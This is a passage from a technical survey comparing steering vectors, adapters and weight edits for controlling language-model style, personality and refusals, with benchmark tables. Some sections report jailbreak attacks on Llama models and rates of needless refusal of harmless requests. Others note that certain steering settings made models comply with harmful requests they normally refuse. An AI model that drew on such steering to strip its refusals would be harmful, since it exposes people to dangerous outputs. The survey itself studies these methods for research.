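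The conversion also doesn't reduce the work of preparing an adapter. GPT-5.5, an OpenAI model, wrote about 10,000 example conversations for each behaviour, and each adapter was trained on up to 1.6 million tokens from them. A difference-in-means vector made from 72 pairs of answers needs about 29,000 tokens. Kunda and colleagues call the data and compute needed for fine-tuning a practical limitation. The method makes most sense for an operator who already has the adapters, or who serves so many behaviours at once that memory matters more than training.

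### Corrections for adapters that interact

Multiplying several adapters' updates by their strengths and adding the results is known as task arithmetic. An operator can also subtract an update to suppress its behaviour. But each adapter trained alone, so two of them may clash when both are on. Kunda and colleagues' second method, HeRD-Merging, adds a correction for each combination. For two behaviours, the update is

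ΔW = s₁ΔW₁ + s₂ΔW₂ + s₁s₂ηR

where R is a trained low-rank matrix and η is a number between 0 and 1. The correction disappears if either strength is zero.

They build a target for how the model should write with both behaviours on from the separate adapters' probabilities, and train R to approach it. Suppose the next word is "thus" with probability 0.01 in the base model, 0.04 with the first adapter and 0.02 with the second. The adapters multiply the probability by 4 and by 2, so the target multiplies it by 8, giving 0.08 before rescaling makes all the words' probabilities add up to 1. After training R, they hold it fixed and choose η to balance closeness to the target against the curvature, the variation between prompts and the size of the correction.

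Each correction also needs its own vector. The plain derivative leaves out the correction, because s₁s₂ hardly changes when both strengths are near zero. Kunda and colleagues therefore work out how the hidden state responds to small weight changes, and apply that response to the whole update, including the correction. Three behaviours need three vectors plus four corrections, one for each pair and one for all three together. Ten behaviours would need 1,013 corrections, though an operator could presumably skip most of the larger combinations.

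### Three styles in every combination

The test used three styles that can appear in any combination: explaining everything through an overcomplicated analogy, writing only in bullet points, and using archaic, showy vocabulary. Each of three models produced 100 answers for each of the eight on-and-off combinations. Small classifiers, almost perfect on held-out examples, detected whether each style was present. Adherence is the share of answers that show a style when the combination includes it, averaged over the three styles.

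| Model | Best earlier method | Extracted vectors, one layer | Extracted vectors, every layer | Merged adapters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 25.4% | 64.7% | 81.2% | 92.4% |
| Mistral-7B | 39.2% | 42.5% | 35.4% | 78.9% |
| Gemma-4-E2B | 31.3% | 32.0% | 34.3% | 68.5% |
| Average | 30.3% | 46.4% | 50.3% | 79.9% |

The extracted vectors and merged adapters both use HeRD-Merging. The 30.3% figure is for Linear AcT, which did best of the earlier methods overall across the three models, and also on Qwen and Gemma individually. ODESteer was the best earlier method on Mistral. It moves the hidden state in several small steps and recomputes the direction each time.

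The extracted vectors' average lead of 16 points over Linear AcT comes mostly from Qwen, where they beat the best earlier method by 39.3 points. Their lead over the best earlier method is 3.3 points on Mistral and 0.7 on Gemma. On Mistral, ODESteer did better than the extracted vectors at bullet points (70.8% against 63.5%), and a vector based on principal components did better at showy vocabulary (53.8% against 47.5%). The extracted vectors came out ahead on Mistral because of analogies, where they scored 16.6% and no earlier method got above 5.5%.

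HeRD-Merging's corrections helped mainly on Qwen, where they raised the average by 9.3 points over the 55.4% reached by vectors made from the plain sum of adapters. On Gemma they added only 0.2 points. The corrections are zero when only one style is on, so all of the Qwen gain must come from combinations. Each style's score covers one case where it appears alone and three where it appears with others, so the gain within combinations is about 12 points.

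Merged adapters did much better than any vector, and the simplest merging method, task arithmetic, was nearly the best. It averaged 78.2%, compared with 79.9% for HeRD-Merging and 78.5% for a variant that randomly drops 90% of each adapter's entries and scales up the rest. TIES, which keeps only the largest fifth of the entries and resolves sign conflicts, scored 60.9%. More complex merging methods therefore seem to offer little benefit, at least for these styles.

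These results also allow a fairly direct comparison of weight arithmetic with activation arithmetic, since the difference-in-means vectors came from the same example conversations. The vectors reached 27.4%, but they acted at only one layer, while the adapters had the large advantage of changing every layer.

### One layer or all of them

Kunda and colleagues restricted the main comparison to a single layer because earlier methods tend to ruin the text when applied at many layers. In their appendix, they apply the extracted vectors at every layer, where the adapters also act. On Qwen, this reduces the gap to the merged adapters from 28 points to 11, so the number of layers explains much of the gap on that model. On Gemma it hardly helps, and on Mistral the vectors do worse than at one layer.

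The vectors fall furthest behind merged adapters on analogies. Averaged over the models, one-layer vectors reach 19.8% on analogies, compared with 74.8% for merged adapters. The gaps are smaller for bullet points (65.9% against 94.4%) and vocabulary (53.6% against 70.6%). This fits the idea that a constant vector works best when every answer needs the same change. Archaic words suit any subject, but an analogy between stroganoff and an orchestra doesn't help answer a question about passwords. On Qwen, however, vectors at every layer reached 66.0% on analogies, so the later layers can evidently make up for much of what the constant lacks. On Mistral, the same change lowered the analogy score from 16.6% to 0.3%.

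The tables show that the vectors' squared length is concentrated in the equivalent of about 7 layers on Qwen, 11 on Mistral and 20 on Gemma. Perhaps vectors work better when fewer layers account for most of the steering, but three models are too few to tell. The sizes of the two approximation errors on each model might also have explained the difference, but the tables don't include them.

Several things make the scores harder to interpret. The classifiers check only for style, so a ruined answer can count as a success. ODESteer has the highest bullet-point score of any vector method on Mistral, yet its sample answer to a question about a failing graphics card begins "This I—II 1 111". The tables give no score for the unsteered models, which almost certainly use bullet points some of the time. The strengths were always 0 or 1, so the experiments don't test graded control. The averages mix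 single styles with combinations, so they don't show whether vectors score lower than adapters because they combine badly or because each one is weak by itself.

### From a vector to a weight edit

*Steer2Edit* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2026) converts in the other direction, from vectors to a change in the weights. It starts with difference-in-means vectors, one each for the attention and feed-forward blocks of every layer, and calculates the weight change from them without gradient training.

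The edit acts on the parts of the model that write into the residual stream, which are the attention heads and the individual units (neurons) of the feed-forward block. Let W be the matrix through which one of these parts writes, and v the vector for its block. The edit is

ΔW = λ·v̂k̂ᵀ

where v̂ is v scaled to length 1 and k̂ is Wᵀv scaled to length 1. The output can therefore change only along v. The choice of k̂ makes the change proportional to what the part already writes in that direction. If an edit increases a head's contribution along v by half, the head writes 3 where it used to write 2, and still writes nothing where it used to write nothing. Unlike the vector it came from, the edit varies with the input.

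The number λ sets how strongly to edit each part. Sun and colleagues take the cosine similarity g between v and the part's average output, and calculate

λ = sign(g)·max(|g| − t, 0)/c

where the operator chooses t and c. With t = 0.2 and c = 0.3, a head with g = 0.5 gets λ = 1, one with g = −0.35 gets −0.5, and one with g = 0.1 stays as it is. Leaving weakly related parts alone turns out to be essential. When the researchers removed the threshold in their safety experiments, the edited models refused almost none of the harmful requests.

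The main safety test used two kinds of automatically generated attack, which add text to a harmful request to get the model to comply. On Llama-2-7B-Chat, the edit raised the average refusal rate from 50% to 88%. A model can achieve that by refusing everything, so Sun and colleagues also tested harmless requests that merely look dangerous:

| Llama-2-7B-Chat | Attacks refused | Harmless requests refused |
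|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 49.9% | 60.1% |
| Vectors, strength 0.5 | 60.5% | 65.8% |
| Vectors, strength 1.5 | 80.1% | 76.0% |
| Steer2Edit | 88.1% | 66.4% |

The edit stopped far more attacks than the vectors did, with about the same number of needless refusals, but it lowered average accuracy on mathematics, programming and common-sense questions from 35.5% to 28.0%. On the 70-billion-parameter version, it raised refusals from 66.6% to 97.0% and lowered accuracy from 51.8% to 35.7%. Vectors at a strength of 1.5 reduced that model's accuracy by a similar amount, to 37.9%, but raised refusals to only 79.4%. Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a newer model, lost less than a percentage point of accuracy as its refusals rose from 73.9% to 98.2%.

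Steer2Edit's improvement may come from choosing the right parts of the model rather than from editing weights. AUSteer, which scales the activations of selected units while the model runs, reached 77.2% refusals with 30.2% accuracy on Llama-2-7B-Chat, and 87.5% refusals with 16.0% accuracy at a stronger setting. Steer2Edit still looks better, with 88.2% refusals and 28.0% accuracy, but its lead over AUSteer is smaller than its lead over vectors that treat every part alike. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that each method selects its own parts, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of changing weights.

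### Steer2Edit against trained updates

Sun and colleagues also compared their edit with full fine-tuning and rank-1 LoRA, both trained on the examples used to make the vectors. Full fine-tuning increased refusals, but it often made the models refuse ordinary requests too, and accuracy fell sharply, especially on Mistral. Full fine-tuning also improved truthfulness modestly while lowering accuracy somewhat, and it shortened reasoning roughly as efficiently as the vectors did. Rank-1 LoRA had little effect in any of the three tests.

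The LoRA adapters could have represented exactly the edit that Steer2Edit calculated, so training must have failed to find it. This rules out limited capacity, which is how Steer2Edit explains LoRA's failure. All the edited heads in a layer write along the same v, so together their edits form a single rank-1 change to the attention block's output matrix. The same holds for the feed-forward block's output matrix, and the adapters covered both of these matrices and five others.

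The training data probably explains much of this result. The adapters were trained only on examples of the wanted behaviour, while the vectors also used examples without it. The datasets were also small. For truthfulness, a judge model labelled 277 of 408 candidate answers truthful. Thinking Machines Lab's rank-1 adapters matched full fine-tuning on mathematics, but they were trained on thousands of problems with a reward for every attempt. The comparison shows that Steer2Edit can beat LoRA when there are only a few hundred examples and LoRA gets no negative ones. It is weak evidence of how a well-trained adapter would perform.

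Sun and colleagues merge their rank-1 edit into the weights, but an operator could instead keep it separate as an adapter on two matrices per layer. For Llama-3.1-8B, the adapter would have about 850,000 parameters and take up 1.7 MB, compared with 42 MB for a rank-8 adapter on all seven matrices. It would still slow the model down somewhat.

Steer2Edit therefore provides input-dependent control without the gradient training usually thought necessary for it. It still needs model-generated answers, labels for them and a search over three settings, which Sun and colleagues say takes minutes per model. The results also depend on how the answers are labelled. When Sun and colleagues replaced the judge for the truthfulness test, the edited Llama-3-8B model's share of truthful answers fell from 53.1% to 50.6%, while its average accuracy elsewhere rose from 62.7% to 66.3%.

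### Why added vectors interfere

Suppose an operator has one vector for extraversion and another for openness to new ideas, and sociable characters in the training examples also tend to be curious. The two vectors will then point partly in the same direction. Take (1, 0) for extraversion and (0.6, 0.8) for openness, which have a cosine similarity of 0.6. Adding both moves the hidden state 1.6 units along each vector instead of 1, so both traits come out stronger than intended. To get an extraverted but conventional character, the operator adds the first vector and subtracts the second, which gives (0.4, −0.8). This moves the hidden state only 0.4 units towards extraversion and 0.4 away from openness, so more than half of each intended shift cancels out.

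*Controllable and explainable personality sliders for LLMs at inference time* found overlap of this kind between separately trained vectors for the Big Five personality traits, particularly extraversion and openness. The paper focuses on a further problem, which arises even if the vectors act at different layers. Each vector comes from a classifier trained to separate high from low examples of a trait using the unsteered model's hidden states. Once a vector is switched on at an earlier layer, later layers receive hidden states that their classifiers were not trained on, so the direction that marked neuroticism in the unsteered states may no longer do so.

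The same mismatch may partly explain why Kunda and colleagues' vectors did badly at every layer on Mistral. They took the derivatives with the adapters switched off, so the measurements were probably outdated for every steered layer after the first. Separately trained adapters have the same mismatch, since each was trained with the others off, yet adding them together worked well. This may be partly because Kunda and colleagues chose three styles that were independent in meaning, whereas personality traits are related. These two studies don't show whether adapters for extraversion and openness would combine as easily.

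### Training each vector on steered states

The personality study solves this by training the vectors in sequence. The first classifier learns from ordinary hidden states. The second learns from a mixture of ordinary states and states that the first vector has shifted by random amounts, the third from states shifted by the first two, and so on. To classify correctly however strongly the earlier vectors are applied, each new classifier has to rely on directions they don't disturb, so the resulting vectors overlap much less.

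In the main test, the researchers tried to make Llama-3-8B more extraverted, more neurotic and less agreeable at the same time. The model answered a standard personality questionnaire with short descriptions of itself, and GPT-4 scored each trait from 1 to 5.

| Method | Extraversion (raise) | Neuroticism (raise) | Agreeableness (lower) | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 3.50 | 2.88 | 4.00 | 9.95 |
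| Separately trained vectors | 3.62 | 3.10 | 3.61 | 27.16 |
| Sequentially trained vectors | 4.20 | 4.10 | 2.62 | 14.54 |
| Sequential, at random layers | 3.30 | 2.92 | 3.83 | 14.79 |

Sequential training moved each trait between 3.5 and 6 times as far as separate training did, with a much smaller rise in perplexity. Macocco and colleagues showed that perplexity is a poor guide to fluency, but sequential training also did better on a second measure of text quality, which fell by 23% with sequential vectors and 40% with separate ones. Scores for truthfulness and common sense hardly changed under either method. The choice of layer mattered just as much as the training method. At random layers, the vectors barely changed neuroticism and moved extraversion in the wrong direction.

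The sequential vectors came close to the researchers' acceptable limits, a 50% rise in perplexity and a 25% fall in the quality measure. The researchers also expect the safe strength of each vector to decrease as more traits are switched on. Even when three vectors are perpendicular, adding them at the same strength moves the hidden state 1.7 times as far as adding one. An operator who wants ten traits may therefore have to apply each one weakly.

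Training the vectors in sequence also makes them less flexible. The paper describes them as reusable parts, and an operator can set each one's strength freely, including to zero. But each vector was trained on states shifted by the earlier ones, so replacing an early vector probably means retraining all the later ones. Separately trained vectors and adapters don't have this dependence.

The questionnaire is also an easy test, because a model that describes itself as anxious in a sentence of under 15 words won't necessarily write like an anxious person over a long conversation. The only trained model in the comparison, fine-tuned on preferred and rejected answers, barely differed from the unsteered one. That suggests weak training, so the comparison doesn't show whether sequential vectors control several traits better than adapters do.

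### Searching for a mixture

In *Steer2Adapt*, Han, Xu and colleagues (2026) accept that vectors overlap. They start with five ready-made vectors for a domain and search for the combination of strengths that most improves a particular task. The vectors represent the Big Five personality traits for reasoning tasks, and fairness, sycophancy, refusal, hallucination and lawfulness for safety tasks.

The search uses only 12 examples, some that the model already answers correctly and some that it gets wrong. A mixture gains points for making the right answer more probable on the examples the model gets wrong, and loses many more for making a correct answer wrong. Bayesian optimisation uses the results so far to propose each new set of strengths. Computing each original vector takes under five minutes on one GPU. The result is a single combined vector, so serving it takes no more computation than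 serving any other.

Han and colleagues tested nine tasks on three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. The mixture improved all 27 average scores, by a mean of 4.6 percentage points. The median gain was only 2.7 points, because a 29.5-point rise in refusals on Mistral pulled up the mean. The best of the five vectors alone gained about 1.8 points. Some of the mixture's advantage over it may come from a finer search, since the mixture's strengths could take any value in a range while the single vectors had only four possible strengths.

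The mixtures show that an operator can't just add the vectors whose names sound right. For programming, the search understandably increased conscientiousness and lowered openness. But for a test of social bias, it relied mostly on honesty and reduced fairness. The best combinations also differed between tasks and models, so each new task needs its own search.

This approach is narrower than the personality sliders. It finds one good setting for one measurable goal and needs examples with known right answers, but it doesn't give the operator independent control over several behaviours. The results also depend on the starting vectors. Performance dropped substantially when Han and colleagues used the safety vectors for reasoning tasks, but adding a few irrelevant vectors to a suitable set did little harm.

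The mixtures also made the models 2.4% worse on average at recognising grammatical sentences. The drop was about 4.5% for each of the mixtures for refusal and against sycophancy, and 2.2% for the one for programming.

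## Designs between the two ends: adaptive strength and generated interventions

Han and colleagues' mixtures still apply one vector at one strength to every token, even where steering is unnecessary. Other recent designs start from a vector or a prompt and add features such as a strength that varies with the text, a way to avoid modifying the answer's tokens, or a network that generates the intervention from a written description.

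### A strength read from the hidden state

The smallest change to h' = h + αv is to calculate α from h. Hsu, Beaglehole and colleagues (2026), in *Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models*, do this with a second vector c and a constant c₀ at each layer:

h' = h + (c·h + c₀)v

This method is called CLAS. Suppose c = (1, −1) and c₀ = 0.5. A token with the hidden state (2, 1) gets a strength of 1.5, and one with (0, 2) gets −1.5, so v is added to the first and subtracted from the second. The best constant strength for these two tokens would be zero. In one demonstration, CLAS made one field of a structured answer more positive and another more negative, while the model copied a third field correctly.

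The direction v comes from a classifier trained on 50 to 200 labelled prompts. Ten example answers are enough to train c and c₀. This took 68 to 218 seconds per task, depending on the model, while searching for a single fixed strength took 20 to 49 times as long. For Llama-3.1-8B, the vectors for all 32 layers contain about 262,000 numbers and take up half a megabyte. That is 64 times the size of a vector for one layer and an eightieth the size of a rank-8 adapter.

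Hsu and colleagues tested CLAS on 11 tasks with 50 prompts each. The table gives average accuracy on ten of them. The eleventh task was to make the model answer requests it normally refuses, and only the two vector methods worked.

| Method | Llama-3.2-1B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-3.1-70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vector, fixed strength | 52.5% | 64.0% | 74.6% | 75.1% |
| CLAS | 58.3% | 86.3% | 83.5% | 88.4% |
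| LoRA, rank 1 | 62.4% | 78.8% | 82.9% | 77.9% |
| ReFT, rank 1 | 65.1% | 76.8% | 73.7% | 84.9% |

The gain from CLAS over a fixed strength depends heavily on the task. Averaged over the models, CLAS raised accuracy from 42% to 76% on school mathematics and from 43% to 65% on translation. It added only 1.5 points for positive sentiment and lost almost 5 for showy vocabulary. This is roughly what the theory predicts, since the change needed for translation has to vary more between tokens than a change of tone does.

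In the comparison with adapters, LoRA and ReFT trained on the same ten answers as CLAS but not on the labelled prompts, so CLAS had more data. LoRA also changed only one matrix per layer. Higher ranks didn't help consistently, but ten answers are very few for training any adapter. The results are good evidence for CLAS when examples are scarce, except on the smallest model.

Varying the strength isn't enough by itself to improve steering. The gate that Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues use, which varies between 0 and 1, did about as well as a fixed strength in the same tests. It is trained to detect when steering is needed, and it scales the steering by the same number at every layer. CLAS is trained on the desired answers and sets the strength separately for each layer, so those two differences may explain some of its advantage over a fixed vector.

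Surprisingly, CLAS works fairly well even with random directions. With a random v at each layer, Qwen reached 72.4% over all 11 tasks, compared with 65.1% for a properly chosen direction at a fixed strength. On the other models, random directions with CLAS scored 5 to 11 points below properly chosen directions at a fixed strength, but still about twice as high as random directions at a fixed strength. The trained strengths evidently carry information about the input that later layers can use, almost regardless of the direction.

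Even a random direction can steer the model, so good steering doesn't prove that the model is using the direction's meaning. This complicates the claim that CLAS is easier to interpret than an adapter. Hsu and colleagues do show that CLAS's usual directions detect the intended concept with 93–97% accuracy, averaged over layers, compared with 70–74% for directions learned by LoRA.

### Learning the strengths from a prompt

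Heyman and Vandeputte (2026), in *Steer Like the LLM*, measure how an effective prompt changes the model's hidden states. They take an answer the model wrote under an instruction, for example to be sycophantic, and run the model over it twice, with and without the instruction. The difference in hidden states at each token is the shift the prompt caused. These shifts were large at some tokens and close to zero at others, so a constant vector cannot reproduce them.

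Their replacement for the prompt is

h' = h + α·ReLU(w·h + b)v

Unlike in CLAS, the calculated strength can't be negative, and w, b and v are trained together. One training objective makes the hidden states match those produced with the prompt, and the other makes the prompted answer more probable.

They tested three personality traits (evil, sycophancy and hallucination) and estimated each method's trait score at the strength where its answers were as coherent as the prompted ones. This avoids a common problem with strength tests, in which a method can score higher by sacrificing coherence. Scores run from 0 to 100. All the trained methods in the table learned to match hidden states.

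| Method | Llama-3.2-3B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference-in-means, one layer | 28.9 | 30.2 | 34.8 |
| Trained vector, one layer | 57.4 | 50.1 | 48.8 |
| Varying strength, one layer | 66.8 | 74.7 | 60.9 |
| Trained vectors, every layer | 95.8 | 91.3 | 83.6 |
| Varying strength, every layer | 92.5 | 96.4 | 83.9 |
| Prompt | 91.5 | 95.7 | 71.6 |

Varying the strength adds between 9 and 25 points when only one layer is steered. It hardly matters when every layer is steered, and constant vectors then do as well as the prompt or better on two of the three models. This may be because the model moves a constant vector's effect to the tokens where it belongs. In the smallest model, the steered hidden states are further from the prompted ones than unsteered states are at the layer where the constant is applied, but closer in later layers.

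Formatting instructions were harder. Models steered with a constant vector at one layer followed them 11–19% of the time, barely more often than unsteered models. Varying the strength at one layer raised this to 55–66%, and prompting reached 62–86%. The real advantage of varying the strength is probably smaller, because the experiment fixed α at 1 for both methods, and Bao and colleagues found that vectors trained and used at a strength of 1 hardly work. Some of these instructions include a detail, such as the number of sections to write, that a single learned behaviour cannot encode.

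On AxBench, the best version, which varied the strength at every layer and learned to match hidden states, beat prompting on both models tested. It scored 0.871 against 0.731 on Gemma-2-2B and 1.120 against 1.075 on Gemma-2-9B. Much of the improvement on the larger model came from the training objective. With steering at only one layer, training a constant vector to match hidden states raised its score from 0.633 to 0.903, and letting its strength vary made no further difference. On the smaller model, however, the same change of objective lowered the score from 0.504 to 0.311.

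The method requires more work before deployment. For each trait, the model answered 20 questions under five instructions, ten times each, and a judge discarded the failures. In return, the instruction takes up no space in the KV cache. But the method only works if the operator already has a prompt that produces the behaviour.

### Training on intermediate levels

An operator who wants half as much of a behaviour needs some definition of half. *DIAL* gets one from the model's own probabilities. If p₀ is the probability of the next token without an instruction and p₁ is its probability with the instruction, the target at level α is proportional to

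p₀^(1 − α) · p₁^α

Classifier-free guidance uses a parameter, α, to adjust how strongly an instruction affects token probabilities. Suppose the instruction raises the probability of "thou" from 0.02 to 0.08. Before rescaling, the target probability is 0.04 at α = 0.5, 0.08 at α = 1 and 0.32 at α = 2. The technique needs no training, but the model has to compute two sets of probabilities for every token. In vLLM, throughput fell to between 41% and 86% of the ordinary level.

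DIAL trains one small adapter to reproduce these targets in a single pass. The adapter reads the written instruction, the current hidden state and the 16 most recent edited states. It then outputs a direction u of length 1 and a threshold τ that depends on α, and the model computes

h' = h + max(0, τ − u·h)u

If τ is 3 and the hidden state has a component of 1 along u, the model adds 2u, but if the component is already 4, it adds nothing. A final step can shrink the result towards the original length of h, by an amount the adapter also chooses. Because both the direction and the strength change from token to token, DIAL is closer to an activation adapter than to a steering vector.

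The adapter gives much finer control than earlier methods. On concepts absent from training, the concept score rose steadily from 0.20 to 1.42 (out of 2) as α went from 0.5 to 2. FLAS, the method introduced in *Beyond Steering Vector*, covered about half that range. Prompting the model to follow an instruction at a certain level didn't give fine control.

DIAL's adapter should match a prompt at α = 1, but its overall AxBench score for new concepts was 0.765, compared with 1.060 for prompting. It came close at α = 2, scoring 1.036. Using the prompt and the adapter together gave 1.218. DIAL is also weaker than prompting at meeting exact requirements, such as answering in a given format. On Gemma-2-9B, the adapter alone met all the requirements in at most 53.8% of cases, compared with 72.8% for prompting and about 77% for the two combined.

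The design does best in serving. On an H200 GPU, the model kept 96–99% of its throughput at batch sizes from 1 to 256, and the time per token hardly changed, though reading the instruction delays the first token. The adapter has 20.6 million parameters, about as many as one rank-8 LoRA adapter for Llama-3.1-8B, but it serves every instruction. With 128 behaviours in a batch, the GPU reads about 41 MB of adapter weights plus a small cache for each instruction, compared with 5.4 GB of weights for 128 separate adapters.

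### Steering only the prompt's tokens

A steering vector added to every token continues to influence the model as it generates its answer. Bao and colleagues compared this with steering only four tokens of the request, the first two and the last two. For a 20-token request and a 128-token answer, this takes 4 vector additions instead of 148, which is the 37-fold reduction they report. With the same request and a 1,000-token answer, the reduction would be 255-fold.

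Avoiding an interruption to the model at each new token matters more than the saving in arithmetic, because those interruptions probably caused most of the slowdown that Xu and colleagues measured. The table shows the effect on control and on a short school mathematics test, which the model took while being steered towards a concept. Both kinds of vector were trained on pairs of answers, as in RePS, and their strength was trained along with their direction.

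| Method | AxBench, 2B | AxBench, 9B | AxBench, 32B | Maths, 2B | Maths, 9B | Maths, 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | – | – | – | 79.0% | 93.0% | 97.0% |
| Prompt | 0.698 | 1.075 | 1.060 | 61.0% | 88.6% | 93.4% |
| Vector, every token | 0.769 | 0.886 | 0.982 | 5.6% | 4.2% | 6.9% |
| Vector, four tokens | 0.803 | 0.905 | 1.102 | 50.3% | 66.8% | 79.2% |

The smaller models are Gemma-2 and the largest is Qwen2.5. Steering four tokens gave slightly better control with far less damage, although prompting still harmed mathematical performance less on every model. The collapse to around 5% is a serious problem for ordinary steering vectors because it cannot be detected from AxBench scores.

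*Training Prompt-only Steering Vectors in a Principled Manner*, a blog post by Yuntai Bao (2026), gives an example in which a model was steered toward the concept "references to video and multimedia content" and a user asked about the book *The Art of Thinking Clearly*. Steering every token produced the claim that the book often contains videos. Steering only the prompt tokens produced a description of the book as a good basis for videos, which at least makes sense.

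Steering only four tokens has two drawbacks. When the mathematics requests ran to about 1,000 tokens, the steering faded on the smaller models. On the 2B model, the overall steering score was 0.39 for four tokens and 0.70 for every token, although on the 32B model four tokens scored higher, at 1.08 compared with 0.90. Steering every token also held up best when users told the model to leave the concept out. Bao and colleagues tried weakening the every-token vectors to 80% and 50% of their trained strength, but this balanced resistance and accuracy less well than steering four tokens.

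Bao's post also reports that an activation adapter adds little at these positions. On one concept, a rank-1 ReFT adapter learned almost the same direction as the vector, with a cosine similarity above 0.96. The first and last tokens of a chat request are fixed markers inserted by the software, so their hidden states vary little between requests, and a shift that depends on the input becomes nearly constant. Adapters still outperformed vectors at teaching a task. On true-or-false reading questions, an older Llama model scored 38% unsteered, 63% with prompt-only vectors at every layer and 68.9% with a rank-8 LoRA.

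### Generating a vector or an adapter from a description

*HYPERSTEER* (Sun, Baskaran and colleagues, 2025) instead addresses the preparation of steering vectors. It trains a hypernetwork to generate a steering vector from a description such as "references to legal terminology". The hypernetwork was trained on about 16,000 AxBench descriptions, each with 72 example answers. It is a modified copy of the language model, with almost as many parameters.

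One version of HyperSteer reads only the description and always outputs the same vector for it. The best version also reads the model's hidden states for the current request, so it can output a different vector each time. These are their AxBench scores at layer 20:

| Method | 2B, seen | 2B, unseen | 9B, seen | 9B, unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HyperSteer, description only | 0.512 | 0.373 | 0.751 | 0.633 |
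| HyperSteer, with the request | 0.742 | 0.608 | 1.091 | 0.934 |
| ReFT-r1, trained separately | 0.509 | – | 0.630 | – |
| Prompting | 0.731 | 0.762 | 1.075 | 1.091 |

"Seen" and "unseen" refer to whether the description was in the training data. On unseen descriptions, the best version outperforms vectors that ReFT-r1 trained specifically for the tested concepts. Much of this comes from reading the request, which adds about 0.24 on the small model and 0.30 on the large one. The vector stays the same for every token within a request, so adapting it between requests seems to help considerably even without adapting it between tokens. Prompting still performs better on unseen descriptions, and Sun and colleagues found that each equal gain in performance required multiplying the amount of training data.

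Text-to-LoRA (Charakorn et al., 2025) generates LoRA adapters from task descriptions. *vSFT* (2026) points out that an operator can then store and edit an adapter as text and generate its weights only when a request needs them. Later work generates adapters from documents and code repositories, and *vSFT* generates them from a supervisor's spoken-style feedback to an agent.

Storing adapters as text saves disk space, but the GPU still has to hold and read the generated weights of every adapter in the batch.

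### When the one-off training pays for itself

Let F be the computation needed to train a shared network, s the computation to prepare one behaviour separately, and g the computation to generate one. The shared network takes less computation overall once the number of behaviours N satisfies

N > F / (s − g)

As a rough guide, take the five to eight minutes that a RePS vector needs as s, and treat g as zero. *DIAL* gives training times for three shared networks on Gemma-2-9B:

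| Shared network | GPU-hours to train | Behaviours needed to repay it |
|---|---|---|
| DIAL | 4.06 | 30–50 |
| FLAS | 18.89 | 140–230 |
| HyperSteer | 102.39 | 770–1,230 |

This doesn't account for differences between GPUs, and it assumes the alternative is a vector trained by gradient descent. Difference-in-means produces a vector in seconds. At ten seconds per vector, even DIAL would have to be used for about 1,460 behaviours to make up for its training time, unless each vector also needed a long search for its strength.

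Sun and colleagues made a more careful calculation for the 2B model. Training one ReFT-r1 vector took about 666 trillion operations. They trained HyperSteer on different numbers of descriptions until it matched the separate vectors' loss, and fitted this curve to the operations per description, in trillions:

88 + 1,521·e^(−0.0034N)

With 100 descriptions, HyperSteer needs about 1,170 trillion operations per description, nearly twice the 666 trillion that separate training needs. The two methods need the same amount at about 284 descriptions. With 1,000 descriptions, HyperSteer needs about 138 trillion operations per description.

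Training on all 16,000 descriptions takes as much computation as training 2,100 separate vectors, according to the same curve. New descriptions then need no further training, but their vectors are less effective. The curve also excludes the computation another model uses to write example answers for every training description.

Serving can use up the computation that HyperSteer saves on training. In its best version, the vector depends on the request, so the hypernetwork must run again each time. On the 2B model, reading a 20-token description takes roughly 0.1 trillion operations. After about 6,400 requests for the same behaviour, the hypernetwork has used as much computation as training a separate vector would have. This version therefore suits an operator with thousands of rarely used behaviours much better than one with a few popular ones.

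### Imitating an author from three abstracts

Generated interventions suit personal writing style, because each user's style is a new behaviour with very little text to learn it from. In *Predicting Steering Vectors and Adapter Weights for Few-Shot Author-Style Transfer*, Popp, Liu and colleagues (2026) had a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model write a research paper's abstract from an outline, in the style of an author represented by three earlier abstracts. They trained one network to predict steering vectors from the three abstracts and another to predict rank-8 LoRA adapters.

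A classifier scored style by checking whether the new abstract most resembled that author's own. For quality, a language model judge chose between the generated abstract and the author's real one. No human readers evaluated the abstracts.

| Method | Style, seen authors | Preferred, seen | Style, unseen authors | Preferred, unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outline only | 31.0% | 97.9% | 22.9% | 97.4% |
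| Three abstracts in the prompt | 28.1% | 91.5% | 18.3% | 90.2% |
| Computed vectors | 34.5% | 94.3% | 26.2% | 95.1% |
| Predicted vectors | 35.0% | 89.6% | 28.4% | 87.5% |
| Predicted adapters | 36.5% | 91.3% | 31.4% | 95.5% |
| Trained LoRA | 49.8% | 38.1% | 37.5% | 39.0% |
| Author's real abstract | 53.2% | – | 41.5% | – |

The style scores have a high baseline because authors keep writing about the same subjects. For seen authors, the model scores 31.0% with no information about the author, and the real abstracts score only 53.2%. Trained LoRA closes about 85% of this gap, and the predicted adapters close about a quarter. For unseen authors, they close 78% and 46% of the gap, respectively.

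Trained LoRA's low preference score overstates its loss of quality. The judge preferred the plain model's abstracts to the human ones 97.9% of the time, so it evidently favors text written by language models. A perfect imitation of the author would win only about half of the comparisons, so successful imitation would account for some of LoRA's drop. But LoRA won only 38.1%, and Popp and colleagues found frequent repetition in its text.

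This LoRA is also a single adapter trained across all the authors. Its prompt includes the three abstracts, so it can copy phrases that the other trained methods are never given. The result doesn't show how well an adapter trained on one author's work would do, and about five abstracts per author was too little text to try this.

Predicted adapters beat predicted vectors on both measures in the table, but the adapters changed only three middle layers, while the vectors acted on all 36. When Popp and colleagues restricted the vectors to the same three layers for seen authors, preference rose to 97.5% and style accuracy fell to 34.0%. The adapters then led by 2.5 points on style, or five abstracts out of 203, and trailed by 6.2 points on preference. Each three-layer adapter is also small, with about 246,000 numbers that take up half a megabyte, though three vectors take up only 15 kB.

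The computed vectors came from subtracting the hidden states for the model's own abstracts from those for the author's. The computed and predicted vectors score about the same on style but point in unrelated directions, with an average cosine similarity of about −0.04, so an operator can't judge a predicted vector by how closely it resembles a computed one. Popp and colleagues also haven't shown that the predictions are specific to each author. All the real abstracts predate modern language models, so some of the gain could come from a general shift towards human writing, which a single constant vector might provide for every author.
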